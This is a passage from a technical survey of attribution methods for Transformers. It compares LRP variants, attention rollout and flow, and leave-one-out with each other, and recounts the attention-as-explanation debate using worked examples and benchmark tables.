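yᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢⱼ] vⱼ

LayerNorm(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ)/[σ] + β

The model's outputs do not change. Running ordinary Gradient×Input on the altered code gives the LRP scores, usually a little faster than on the original code because there is less to differentiate.

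In the earlier example, x = (1, 2, 6) and f is the third normalised value, 1.389. With σ fixed at 2.160, the slopes of f are −1/(3σ), −1/(3σ) and 2/(3σ), or −0.154, −0.154 and 0.309. The third column below shows each slope multiplied by its input.

| Entry | Gradient×Input | With σ constant | Drop in f if set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044 | −0.154 | 0.052 |
| 2 | −0.110 | −0.309 | −0.008 |
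| 6 | 0.066 | 1.852 | 2.613 |
| Sum | 0 | 1.389 | 2.657 |

The new scores sum to the output, and the 6 gets by far the largest, but the scores do not match the effect of removing an entry. Setting the 1 to zero raises σ from 2.160 to 2.494, and f falls slightly. The 1's score of −0.154 implies that f would rise by 0.154, which would be true if σ stayed at 2.160. The scores sum correctly because the rule leaves out the effect that each entry has through σ.

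Holding the weights constant also corrects the totals for attention. In the earlier two-token example, the Gradient×Input totals of 1.301 and −0.301 become 0.881 and 0.119, which are the head's actual outputs. The whole score goes to the token whose value is 1.

Most of the practical gain came from the LayerNorm change. Ali and colleagues also tested the two changes separately on nine datasets, using the earlier test of adding tokens or graph nodes in order of their scores. Using both changes gave the best result on all nine. The LayerNorm change alone came within 0.015 of that result on every dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attention change alone helped on most datasets but slightly lowered the result on two, including IMDB, a set of full-length movie reviews.

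They also used the method to check whether a public sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, relied on names. Names such as "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed its predictions most strongly towards positive, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" were among those that pushed most strongly towards negative. The developer worried about "eastwood" would want this kind of finding, but nobody knew the true influence of these names, so the finding could not be used to test the method.

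### Credit for where the model looks

Treating attention weights as constants gives queries and keys a score of zero, so a token gets credit for the information a head copied from it but none for directing the head's attention. In the earlier example about Shakespeare and Walton, the phrase "the author of the play" would get no credit if it affected the answer only by changing the attention weights.

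Giving credit to both the weights and the values can count the same score twice. If the ε-rule treats each in turn as the constant, each receives the full score and the total doubles. In 2020, Chefer, Gur and Wolf rescaled the two sets of scores to restore conservation, then combined the results with attention weights and gradients from every layer. The rescaling corrects the total but doesn't justify how it is split between the weights and the values.

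Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, start from a rule for products instead. If z = ab, each factor gets half the score:

R(a) = R(b) = ½R(z)

AttnLRP argues that both factors of a product are equally necessary, because the product is zero if either one is. Earlier, integrated gradients also divided the term ab evenly for the same function. For a head's output, AttnLRP first divides the score among the terms aᵢⱼvⱼ in proportion to their size, then splits each share equally between the weight and the value.

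The half that goes to the attention weights must still pass through the softmax. If sⱼ is the attention score that produced the weight aⱼ, the rule is

R(sⱼ) = sⱼ · (R(aⱼ) − aⱼ Σₘ R(aₘ))

The score for sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d then goes half to the query and half to the key. LayerNorm's divisor stays constant, as in CP-LRP.

For the head with attention scores of 2 and 0 and values of 1 and 0, the output is 0.881. The rules give 0.440 each to the first value and the first attention weight. The softmax rule then turns the weight's 0.440 into 2 × (0.440 − 0.881 × 0.440), or about 0.105, for the first score. This is split equally between the query and the first key, which get 0.052 each. The value, query and key together get 0.545, well short of 0.881.

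The missing 0.335 goes to what Achtibat and colleagues treat as a hidden bias in the softmax. They point out that a softmax over N scores gives every token a weight of 1/N even when all the scores are zero, so part of its output does not come from its input. The total is conserved if we count this bias as an extra input, but not if we add up only the tokens' relevance scores. This explains why Arras and colleagues say the softmax rule does not conserve the total, while other papers call AttnLRP's rules conservative.

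Forcing the softmax to pass on its whole score can cause worse problems. If an attention score is exactly zero but receives a nonzero share, the ε-rule in the preceding layer divides that share by ε alone, and the result is extremely large. Achtibat and colleagues compared four ways of handling the softmax in Meta's language model Llama 2 7B, using a question about a 1922 Everest expedition. The token scores lay between −4 and 4 under both AttnLRP and CP-LRP. The other two rules, which kept the total strictly constant, gave positive and negative scores as large as 10¹⁵ in magnitude, and their pictures looked like random noise.

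AttnLRP does not fix saturation, because its softmax rule is the same as Gradient×Input for that layer. In the earlier example with attention scores of 5 and 0, the query and the first key together receive 0.017 out of an output of 0.993. Half of the output is assigned to the attention weight, and the hidden bias absorbs most of what remains of that half. If a head attends almost entirely to "Shakespeare", the phrase that made it do so still receives almost no relevance.

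### How much AttnLRP improves the scores

Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 2 7B by removing tokens in order of their scores. If the scores are good, removing the most important tokens first should lower the model's output quickly, and removing the least important first should lower it slowly. They measured each method by the area between the two output curves, so a larger area is better.

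| Method | IMDB reviews | Next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Only about half of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP came from attention. Llama's feed-forward blocks multiply two vectors entry by entry, and AttnLRP splits the score equally between those too. With AttnLRP's rules in the attention blocks alone, the results were 2.09 and 9.49. Mixtral 8x7B, which also uses a softmax to choose among several feed-forward blocks, showed a similar pattern on questions with a known answer in the text. The share of cases where the top-scoring token was in that answer rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the new attention rules, and to 0.96 with all the new rules.

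For an image classifier, the rule for attention mattered much less than the rule for linear layers. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε-rule in its linear layers and 6.06 with the γ-rule, which gives more weight to contributions that have the same sign as the output. AttnLRP with the γ-rule scored 6.19, about the same as CP-LRP with that rule. γ has to be tuned to the model and the data.

AttnLRP is also easy to run with ordinary gradients. Arras and colleagues write a product as

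ab = ½ab + [½ab]

and detach the second half. The output stays the same while the gradient halves, which gives exactly the equal split. Their version ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software on BERT, and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B.

### Following the residual stream instead

ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues proposed in 2023, computes token scores differently. It relies on the final vector in a model like GPT-2 being a sum of the outputs of all the blocks. If the final LayerNorm's divisor is held constant, each block's contribution to the logit is the dot product of its output with the predicted token's column of the unembedding matrix.

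ALTI-Logit then divides each attention block's contribution among the vectors the block read, again holding the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor constant. These vectors already mix information from several tokens, so the method also estimates how much of each vector came from each original token. It makes a table of these shares for every layer and multiplies the tables. Suppose an attention block adds 2 to the logit by reading the vector at "dull", and 30% of that vector came from "not" and 70% from "dull" itself. The word "not" then gets 0.6 and "dull" gets 1.4.

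The contributions of the feed-forward blocks stay where they are. As Arras and colleagues summarise it, leaving out biases,

Σₜ Rₜ + Σₗ R(FFNₗ) = logit

where t runs over the tokens and l over the layers. If the feed-forward blocks add 6 to a logit of 10, the token scores sum to only 4. The method conserves the total but leaves part of it unexplained in terms of words, whereas LRP sends the feed-forward blocks' share back to the tokens.

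| Method | LayerNorm's divisor | Attention weights | Feed-forward contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | Varies | Vary | Go back to tokens |
| CP-LRP | Constant | Constant | Go back to tokens |
| AttnLRP | Constant | Get half of each product | Go back to tokens |
| ALTI-Logit | Constant | Constant | Stay with the block |

ALTI-Logit is harder to adapt to different models than the detach method, because it needs a specially written second pass through the network. Its first version covered only models that, like GPT-2, normalise before each block. Arras and colleagues extended it to Llama but not to BERT, because supporting BERT would have required a substantial redesign.

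### Credit for position

BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector p to each token's embedding e. LRP can pass a score back to the sum e + p, but if the explanation reports only e's share, the scores again add up to the wrong total. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier LRP methods for Transformers all ignore position. They use the ε-rule to divide the score at the sum between e and p in proportion to their values. In three sizes of DeiT, an image classifier, position accounted for 17%, 22% and 9% of the total.

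Llama encodes a token's position by rotating its query and key rather than adding a position vector. The rotation angles depend on the position, so the dot product of a query and a key reflects the distance between their tokens. The new method treats the rotation as one factor in a product and gives it half the score of each rotated query and key. Each layer has its own rotation, and the method adds the rotation scores from all layers to the token's total.

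The paper supports this with a small model whose output depends only on position. Its query, key and value matrices are all zero, its attention depends only on the distance between tokens, and every value equals the same bias b. Existing LRP rules assign zero relevance to both tokens. This is right for the words themselves, since replacing either token with a different word would not change the output. But it misses the effect of the first token's presence, since masking that token would reduce the model's output at the second token from b to zero.

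Bakish and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and IMDB reviews to repeat the test of adding tokens to an empty input. AttnLRP scored 0.779, position scores alone 0.771, and the two combined 0.796. Position alone came surprisingly close to AttnLRP, but the position scores also reflect the words, because they derive from the scores of the queries and keys, which depend on both.

The reason for the improvement is also unclear. The final score adds up only the positive entries in each layer, so it no longer sums to the model's output, even though the paper mainly criticizes earlier methods for violating conservation. Without this layer-by-layer summing of positive entries, the result fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP. Part of the gain may therefore come from how the method adds up scores and not from position.

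### One function, two explanations

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found a more basic problem with splitting products equally. They consider the function

f = x₁ · x₂ · x₃

with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, so that f = 24. A program can compute it as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃). In the first case, the equal split gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which then passes 6 to each of its factors. In the second case, x₁ gets the 12.

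| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

This violates implementation invariance, the principle that two networks with the same output for every input should have the same explanation. The equal split depends on the brackets, which do not affect the model's behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the principle as an axiom in 2017 and showed that LRP could violate it when a network's ReLU functions were rearranged. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out satisfy it because they depend only on the function the network computes.

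Splitting the 24 among all three factors at once would give each 8 and remove the problem in this case. Achtibat and colleagues state their rule for any number of factors, but a program that multiplies two at a time never applies the three-factor version. Detaching also requires a choice, because holding two factors constant gives the third all 24, and nothing in the function determines which factor that should be.

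To test whether the problem arises in a trained network, You and colleagues built two small attention models that recognise handwritten MNIST digits. They left out the softmax, so each model multiplies only three matrices, the queries Q, keys K and values V. One computes (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV). Both use the same trained weights and give the same answers, which are right 85% of the time.

AttnLRP's pixel scores for the two models had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out, which sets one pixel at a time to zero, each gave identical scores for both. AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one model and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients did no better, with a correlation of −0.37, so a method can pass the invariance test and still disagree strongly with the effect of removing pixels.

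A standard Transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, so a programmer cannot regroup them. The experiment shows that the equal-split rule can depend on the implementation, but it does not measure how much this affects BERT or Llama.

### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

You et al. next compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT classifiers for the short excerpts in SST2 and the full reviews in IMDB. For each text, they masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted label's logit, and calculated the correlation r between these changes and each method's scores. These leave-one-out changes measure a definite property of the model, but they may not be the right reference for judging the scores.

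On SST2, the average correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On IMDB the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. The researchers suggest that longer reviews contain more related words, which may explain the smaller difference. Integrated gradients had a correlation close to zero on both datasets.

They attribute AttnLRP's weaker agreement mainly to its softmax rule and give two reasons. A softmax produces nonzero weights even when nothing in the input warrants them, and the rule uses slopes at the current attention scores, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a token. Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the softmax rule, because switching to CP-LRP also removes the equal splits between weights and values and between queries and keys.

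The switch can also apply to only some of BERT's 12 layers. The table gives the correlation with leave-one-out for a selection of these mixtures.

| Layers with constant attention weights | SST2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

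On SST2, the middle and later layers matter most, and changing only layers 7 to 12 does slightly better than changing all layers. You and colleagues describe the same pattern for both datasets, but their IMDB results fit it less well. The best mixtures on IMDB change the first seven to nine layers, and changing only the last three lowers the correlation. AttnLRP's rules may help in some layers and hurt in others, but two datasets and one type of model are too few to tell which layers.

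The ranking of the two methods also depends on the test. AttnLRP clearly beat CP-LRP when Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from Llama's input in order of importance. You and colleagues write that CP-LRP also lags behind on such insertion and deletion tests, but their BERT results are mixed. They compared removing the least important tokens first with removing the most important first, where a larger gap is better. The gap was 0.83 for AttnLRP and 0.79 for CP-LRP on SST2, but 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP on IMDB.

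Leave-one-out itself scored 0.78 and 3.14 on this test, below both LRP methods. One reason could be redundancy. If a review contains five words of praise, leave-one-out may rank all five low, even though removing them together would have a large effect. Agreeing with leave-one-out and doing well when many tokens are removed are therefore different goals, and a method can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

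### What a correct total guarantees

Conservation gives scores a scale. If a token scores 2 and the logit is 10, the token accounts for a fifth of the logit under the chosen rules, and one can compare that share across sentences. Checking for conservation also reveals faults such as the near-total loss at LayerNorm. Arras and colleagues suggest using it to check software, since the token scores should sum to the logit when all the model's biases are set to zero.

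But a method can conserve the total and still divide it wrongly, as with the two-input function earlier. For x₁x₂x₃, the leave-one-out scores sum to 72, three times the output, so a method that conserves the total can at best match their proportions.

It also doesn't settle how to treat redundancy. The earlier function for two copies of the same information was f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), with both copies equal to 1. A program could compute the same function as a + b − ab. In that form, LRP gives 1 to a, 1 to b and −1 to the product, which splits its −1 equally between the copies, so each ends up with ½. In the first form, both brackets are zero, so the constant 1 receives the whole score and each copy gets 0.

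## Do attention weights show which inputs mattered?

CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit hold the attention weights constant and calculate what passes through them. A simpler kind of explanation, which needs no backward pass, shows the weights themselves, usually by shading each word according to the attention it receives.

The weights also seem to carry linguistic information. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) cites two 2019 studies. Vig and Belinkov found that attention in a Transformer language model matched grammatical relations best in the middle layers. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that follow particular relations. In an example from *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), one of these heads links the verb "baked" to its object "cake". Eggen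 and colleagues argue that a good explanation should use mechanisms central to the model, although they accept that attention weights do not directly determine its output.

When we find that an attention head links verbs to their objects, we learn something about that head, but not whether a given prediction depended on the link.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

A token with a large attention weight contributes very little if its value vector is tiny. Suppose a head gives "the" a weight of 0.9 and "dull" a weight of 0.1. At a weight of 1, the value vector for "the" would add 0.01 to the logit, and the one for "dull" would add 3. The actual contributions are 0.009 and 0.3, so "dull" contributes about 33 times as much as "the" with a ninth of the attention.

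In deeper layers, the vector at a token's position also contains information from other tokens. A later head that attends to "dull" may be using the negation that an earlier layer copied there from "not", so a heatmap of the later layer would highlight "dull" instead of "not".

The attention weights don't include the residual connection, which also carries the information at "dull" to the next layer, even if every head at that position attends only to other words.

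A developer must also decide how to combine the heads' weights. Suppose one head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second token ranks highest by average weight (0.4, against 0.3 for each of the others) but lowest by maximum weight (0.4, against 0.6).

### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to follow attention through all the layers in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Attention rollout first averages the heads in each layer to get one matrix A, whose rows show how each token divides its attention. To allow for the residual connection, it then averages A with the identity matrix I, which stands for each token keeping its own vector:

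Â = ½A + ½I

Finally, it multiplies the matrices Â from all the layers.

Take two tokens and two identical layers. The first token attends only to itself, and the second gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and 0.4 to itself. The rows of A are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4), so the rows of Â are (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.7). Multiplying Â by itself gives a second row of

(0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3, 0.7 × 0.7) = (0.51, 0.49)

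Rollout therefore attributes 51% of the second token's final vector to the first token and 49% to the second. Without the identity matrix, the shares would be 84% and 16%.

Rollout assumes the even split between attention and the residual connection. The real proportions depend on the vectors, and a block whose output is much shorter than the residual stream changes the stream far less than rollout implies. This error builds up with depth. After 12 such layers, rollout would put the second token's share of its own vector at 0.7¹², or about 1.4%, whatever the vectors contained. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the model's internal vectors change. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, rollout also ignores which output we want to explain.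 So it gives the same scores for "why positive?" and "why negative?".

Attention flow uses the same weights but treats them as the capacities of pipes. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the final vector. In the two-token example, the second token's final vector has two routes to the first token. One has capacities of 0.3 and 1, and the other 0.7 and 0.3. Each can carry 0.3, so the first token scores 0.6. The only route to the second token has capacities of 0.7 and 0.7, so it scores 0.7. Flow therefore ranks the second token higher, the reverse of rollout's ranking.

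Flow also takes a lot of computation. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by about four for rollout and about 16 for flow. *AtMan* (2023) describes flow as too computationally demanding for large language models.

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from comparisons with other explanations. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, reports that they agree more closely with gradient-based scores than raw attention does, but this comparison uses one disputed method to judge another. *AtMan* also tested rollout on a generative model with SQuAD, a set of questions about passages that contain the answers. Rollout's average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which alters the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for classifiers, so part of the gap may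 come from adapting it to a generative model.

### Including the values

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a more direct correction in 2020. They measure the length of the whole vector that token j adds at token i:

Value-weighted norm = ‖aᵢⱼ W vⱼ‖

where W is the matrix that the block applies to the head's output. A token with a large weight and a tiny value now gets a low score, as "the" should in the earlier example. But a length is never negative, so the norm cannot show cancellation. If one token adds 2 to an entry of the stream and another subtracts 2, both score 2, though together they change nothing.

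Value Zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The score is how much another token's vector changes at the end of the layer, after the residual connection, LayerNorm and feed-forward block. This shows what the zeroed token supplied given where the head attended, whereas masking shows what the model would have done without the token. In the earlier case of two tokens that both have a value of 1, masking one leaves the head's output at 1, but zeroing one value lowers the output to 0.5 if their weights are equal.

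Both methods score one layer at a time. To score the whole model, a developer still has to combine the layers, for instance with rollout, and then connect the result to a particular output. Eggen and colleagues make that connection by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class's logit with respect to that weight. They set negative gradients to zero and average the products over all heads and layers. The scores then depend on the class, but LayerNorm distorts the gradients and therefore the scores.

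### Different attention, same prediction

The best-known dispute about attention began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which mainly studied BiLSTMs rather than Transformers. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time in both directions and produces a vector for each word, which can contain information from the entire text. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer uses it to make the prediction.

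Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ to compare attention weights with two reference measures, gradients and leave-one-out. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights constant when computing the gradients, as in the later CP-LRP method. The last column below is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging.

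| Dataset and class | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST reviews, negative | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Patient records, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

In the BiLSTM, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention on all but one dataset. Agreement with attention was much higher in the simpler model, where each vector describes a single word and a weight on the vector is therefore close to a weight on the word. This suggests that agreement is lower in the BiLSTM because each of its vectors mixes information from several words.

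They next changed the attention weights of trained models and kept everything else fixed. In one negative movie review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and scored the review 0.01 for positive sentiment. A very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", gave the same score. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the output by no more than 0.01, and found very different ones for many texts in most datasets. An exception was the records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic. A few words in a record can settle that diagnosis, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

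Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. They added that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth either. The shuffling experiment does not rely on those measures, but it is also limited because a model may have several sufficient reasons for a prediction.

### Removing what the model attends to

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. This was an easier test because it didn't cover whether those vectors still represent the original words. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible classes. To remove a vector, they set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to one.

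Removing the vector with the highest attention weight nearly always had at least as much effect as removing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases it didn't change the predicted class. This was true even for models that attended to whole sentences, although documents typically had ten or fewer sentences.

Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. An ideal ranking would find the smallest set whose removal changes the class, but checking every possible set takes too long, so they tested whether another ranking could change it with fewer removals. One alternative ordered the vectors by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight.

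The gradient ranking was usually faster than the attention ranking. In all sixteen models that mixed information between neighbouring words or across the entire text before the attention layer, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for separate words, although the two papers used different references.

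Even with the better rankings, the predicted class often changed only after a large share of the vectors had been removed. Several sentences in a text may each be enough to identify its topic, such as sports. Much of attention's apparent failure could therefore be due to redundancy in the input, which also causes gradients and leave-one-out to fail.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the model that computes them. Many sets of weights will produce the same output, because an IMDB review in the dataset has 179 tokens on average and the output is a single number. This is true whether or not a trained model would produce those weights.

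They first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word equal weight. On AG News articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On IMDB it fell from 0.902 to 0.879, and on the diabetes records from 0.775 to 0.706. If a model does nearly as well with equal weights, shuffling its learned weights provides little evidence about attention in models that need it.

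Next they trained a second BiLSTM to imitate the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This is a fairer test because one set of parameters has to produce the weights for all texts. On IMDB, one such model reached an F1 of 0.906, and its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. Two models can therefore make the same predictions with very different attention, even under this constraint. But for a given change in predictions, the attention could not change as much as it did in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search.

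Their last test gave the weights to a simpler model that sees each word separately. The table shows that model's F1 scores with weights from four sources. The last row uses weights from imitators they had pushed further from the original attention, to average distances of about 0.58 to 0.65.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
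| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on all four datasets, so they contain information about which words are useful for the task. Unlike the references in the earlier papers, this one measures whether the weights help another model predict the label. A word can be useful for that without having determined the first model's prediction.

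On IMDB, the imitator BiLSTM scored 0.905 with its own attention weights, but the simple model scored only 0.700 with the same weights. This is probably because the BiLSTM had copied information from the useful words into the vectors at other positions and attended to those positions. If so, a heatmap of the weights would highlight words that carry little information by themselves.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should caution anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in the weights. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova ask why someone who wants to score input words faithfully, such as a developer debugging a classifier, would prefer attention to gradients and other methods designed for that purpose. The three 2019 papers could not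 establish which method was right, because the words their models relied on were unknown. Zhou and colleagues later knew which words their models relied on because they had planted them.

### What carries over to Transformers

In a BiLSTM classifier, the BiLSTM mixes information across words before the attention layer, so the model can often perform well without carefully chosen attention weights. In a Transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, so changing the weights should hurt performance more.

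Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers of BERT and of a Transformer that translates between English and German. Performance fell substantially on classifying single texts, comparing pairs of texts and translating, so the finding that shuffling attention barely matters does not carry over to these models.

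Even among recurrent models, how much the attention weights mattered depended on the task. One model's accuracy on SST fell by only 1 point, from 83.4%, when its attention weights were kept equal throughout training and use. On SNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among the three labels. Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention in single-text recurrent classifiers acts more like a gate, adjusting how much of each vector gets through.

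Measuring task performance after shuffling the attention weights shows that Transformers depend on those weights. It cannot show that the token with the highest weight mattered most, because shuffling disturbs every token at once. Transformers also have the problem of mixed vectors, at every layer after the first. By BERT's last layers, the vectors being attended to have already been mixed with information from other words many times.

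### What the formulas have in common

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (ICML 2024) compares the methods in a Transformer simple enough to analyse mathematically. The model has one attention layer with several heads and a linear output layer, but no residual connections, LayerNorm or feed-forward blocks. It classifies a text using the attention output at a special classification token.

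For one head, let q be the query at that token, w the weights of the output layer, and y = Σₛ aₛvₛ the head's output. The gradient with respect to the embedding of token t is

∇ₜf = aₜ (W_vᵀw + (w · (vₜ − y)) W_kᵀq / √d)

where W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term is the token's effect through its value, and the second is its effect through its key. The second contains aₜ(vₜ − y), the slope that vanishes when the softmax saturates. Since aₜ multiplies both terms, gradients tend to correlate with attention in this model, but they also depend on the values and the output layer.

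The paper derives a similar formula for LIME, the method based on randomly masking words. For long texts with no repeated words,

LIME score of t ≈ 1.5 w · (aₜvₜ − aₜ*vₜ*)

where aₜ* and vₜ* are the attention and value that the unknown-word token would have in the same position. Suppose that this token contributes nothing. Three words in a long review might then have these scores:

| Word | Attention aₜ | Effect of value w · vₜ | LIME score |
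|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 0.03 | −2 | −0.09 |
| great | 0.02 | 4 | 0.12 |

Attention weights rank "the" first and "great" last, and they cannot show that "dull" counts against a positive label. LIME gives "the" a score of zero because its value has no effect on the output. But LIME's scores depend on the token that replaces each word. If the replacement, the unknown-word token, contributed as much as "great", LIME would give "great" a score of zero too.

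This comparison uses the model's own formula as its reference, so it proves that attention leaves out parts of the computation that the other two methods include, but not that either of those methods gives the right answer. Whether additive scores like LIME's can describe a Transformer at all is a separate question. The formulas apply only to one layer. The paper tested a model with six layers and six heads on one negative IMDB review, where LIME's scores had a correlation of −0.42 with average attention in the first layer. Ignoring the signs of LIME's scores raised the correlation to 0.67. One review is too little to show how well the result extends to deeper models.

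### Moving attention in language models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model retain earlier context because of the attention they attract. In GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 3.2 and Meta's OPT-1.3B, they added a number δ to the attention scores of these tokens before the softmax, in every head and layer.

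At δ = 2, mean attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24% in relative terms. In OPT, for example, it rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 per token. The reference in this study was the model's behaviour. If attention to these tokens drives the use of context, increasing it should improve predictions.

GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement. Llama 3.2 3B got worse by up to 5.03 percentage points, although only two runs support that figure. OPT improved by up to 2.82 points when the relevant word was close and got worse by up to 1.53 points when it was further away, so the net effect was near zero. By contrast, inserting new commas at clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's and OPT-1.3B's predictions less than inserting random words at random positions did. Dangal and Shakya infer that these tokens matter through the information their vectors accumulate rather than the amount of attention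 they receive.

The null results are weaker evidence than they appear. A δ of 2 multiplies a token's share by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales the weights, so a final rise of 16% to 24% is modest. The researchers confirmed the rise only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results are for tokens 40 to 90 positions back. Applying the same δ to every head could also help some heads and hurt others.

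They also report that attention fails to predict which model retrieves facts better, but their figures for the two stronger models suggest the opposite. Between distances of 5 and 80 tokens, average attention fell by 90% in Llama 3.2 1B and by 82% in OPT. OPT, whose attention fell less, also did better at 80 tokens, ranking the correct name above three distractors in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for Llama. The stronger evidence against using attention to predict retrieval is that both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, even though their attention to distant tokens was far lower. However, moving the fact further back also changed its spacing from the distractors, which could explain some of that improvement.

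## Why does removing words not settle whether an explanation is right?

Dangal and Shakya judged attention by changing it and observing how the models' predictions changed. Most tests of attributions change the words instead. If "dull" matters more than "the" in a review, removing "dull" should change the prediction more. A developer can run this test on any model and any text without knowing the right explanation. But the result also depends on how the model processes text with missing words.

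### Deletion, insertion and single cuts

The earlier tests of LRP removed or added tokens in order of their scores. A deletion curve shows the model's output as the test removes tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, so a smaller area under it is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds tokens in the same order, so a larger area is better. Many papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area.

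DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures that make a single cut instead. Let r be the words that an explanation selects and p the probability of the model's original prediction. In the form that Sarpong and Commey give, both measures are drops in p:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If removing a word only took away its information, high comprehensiveness would show that the model needed at least some of the selected words, and sufficiency near zero would show that those words were enough by themselves.

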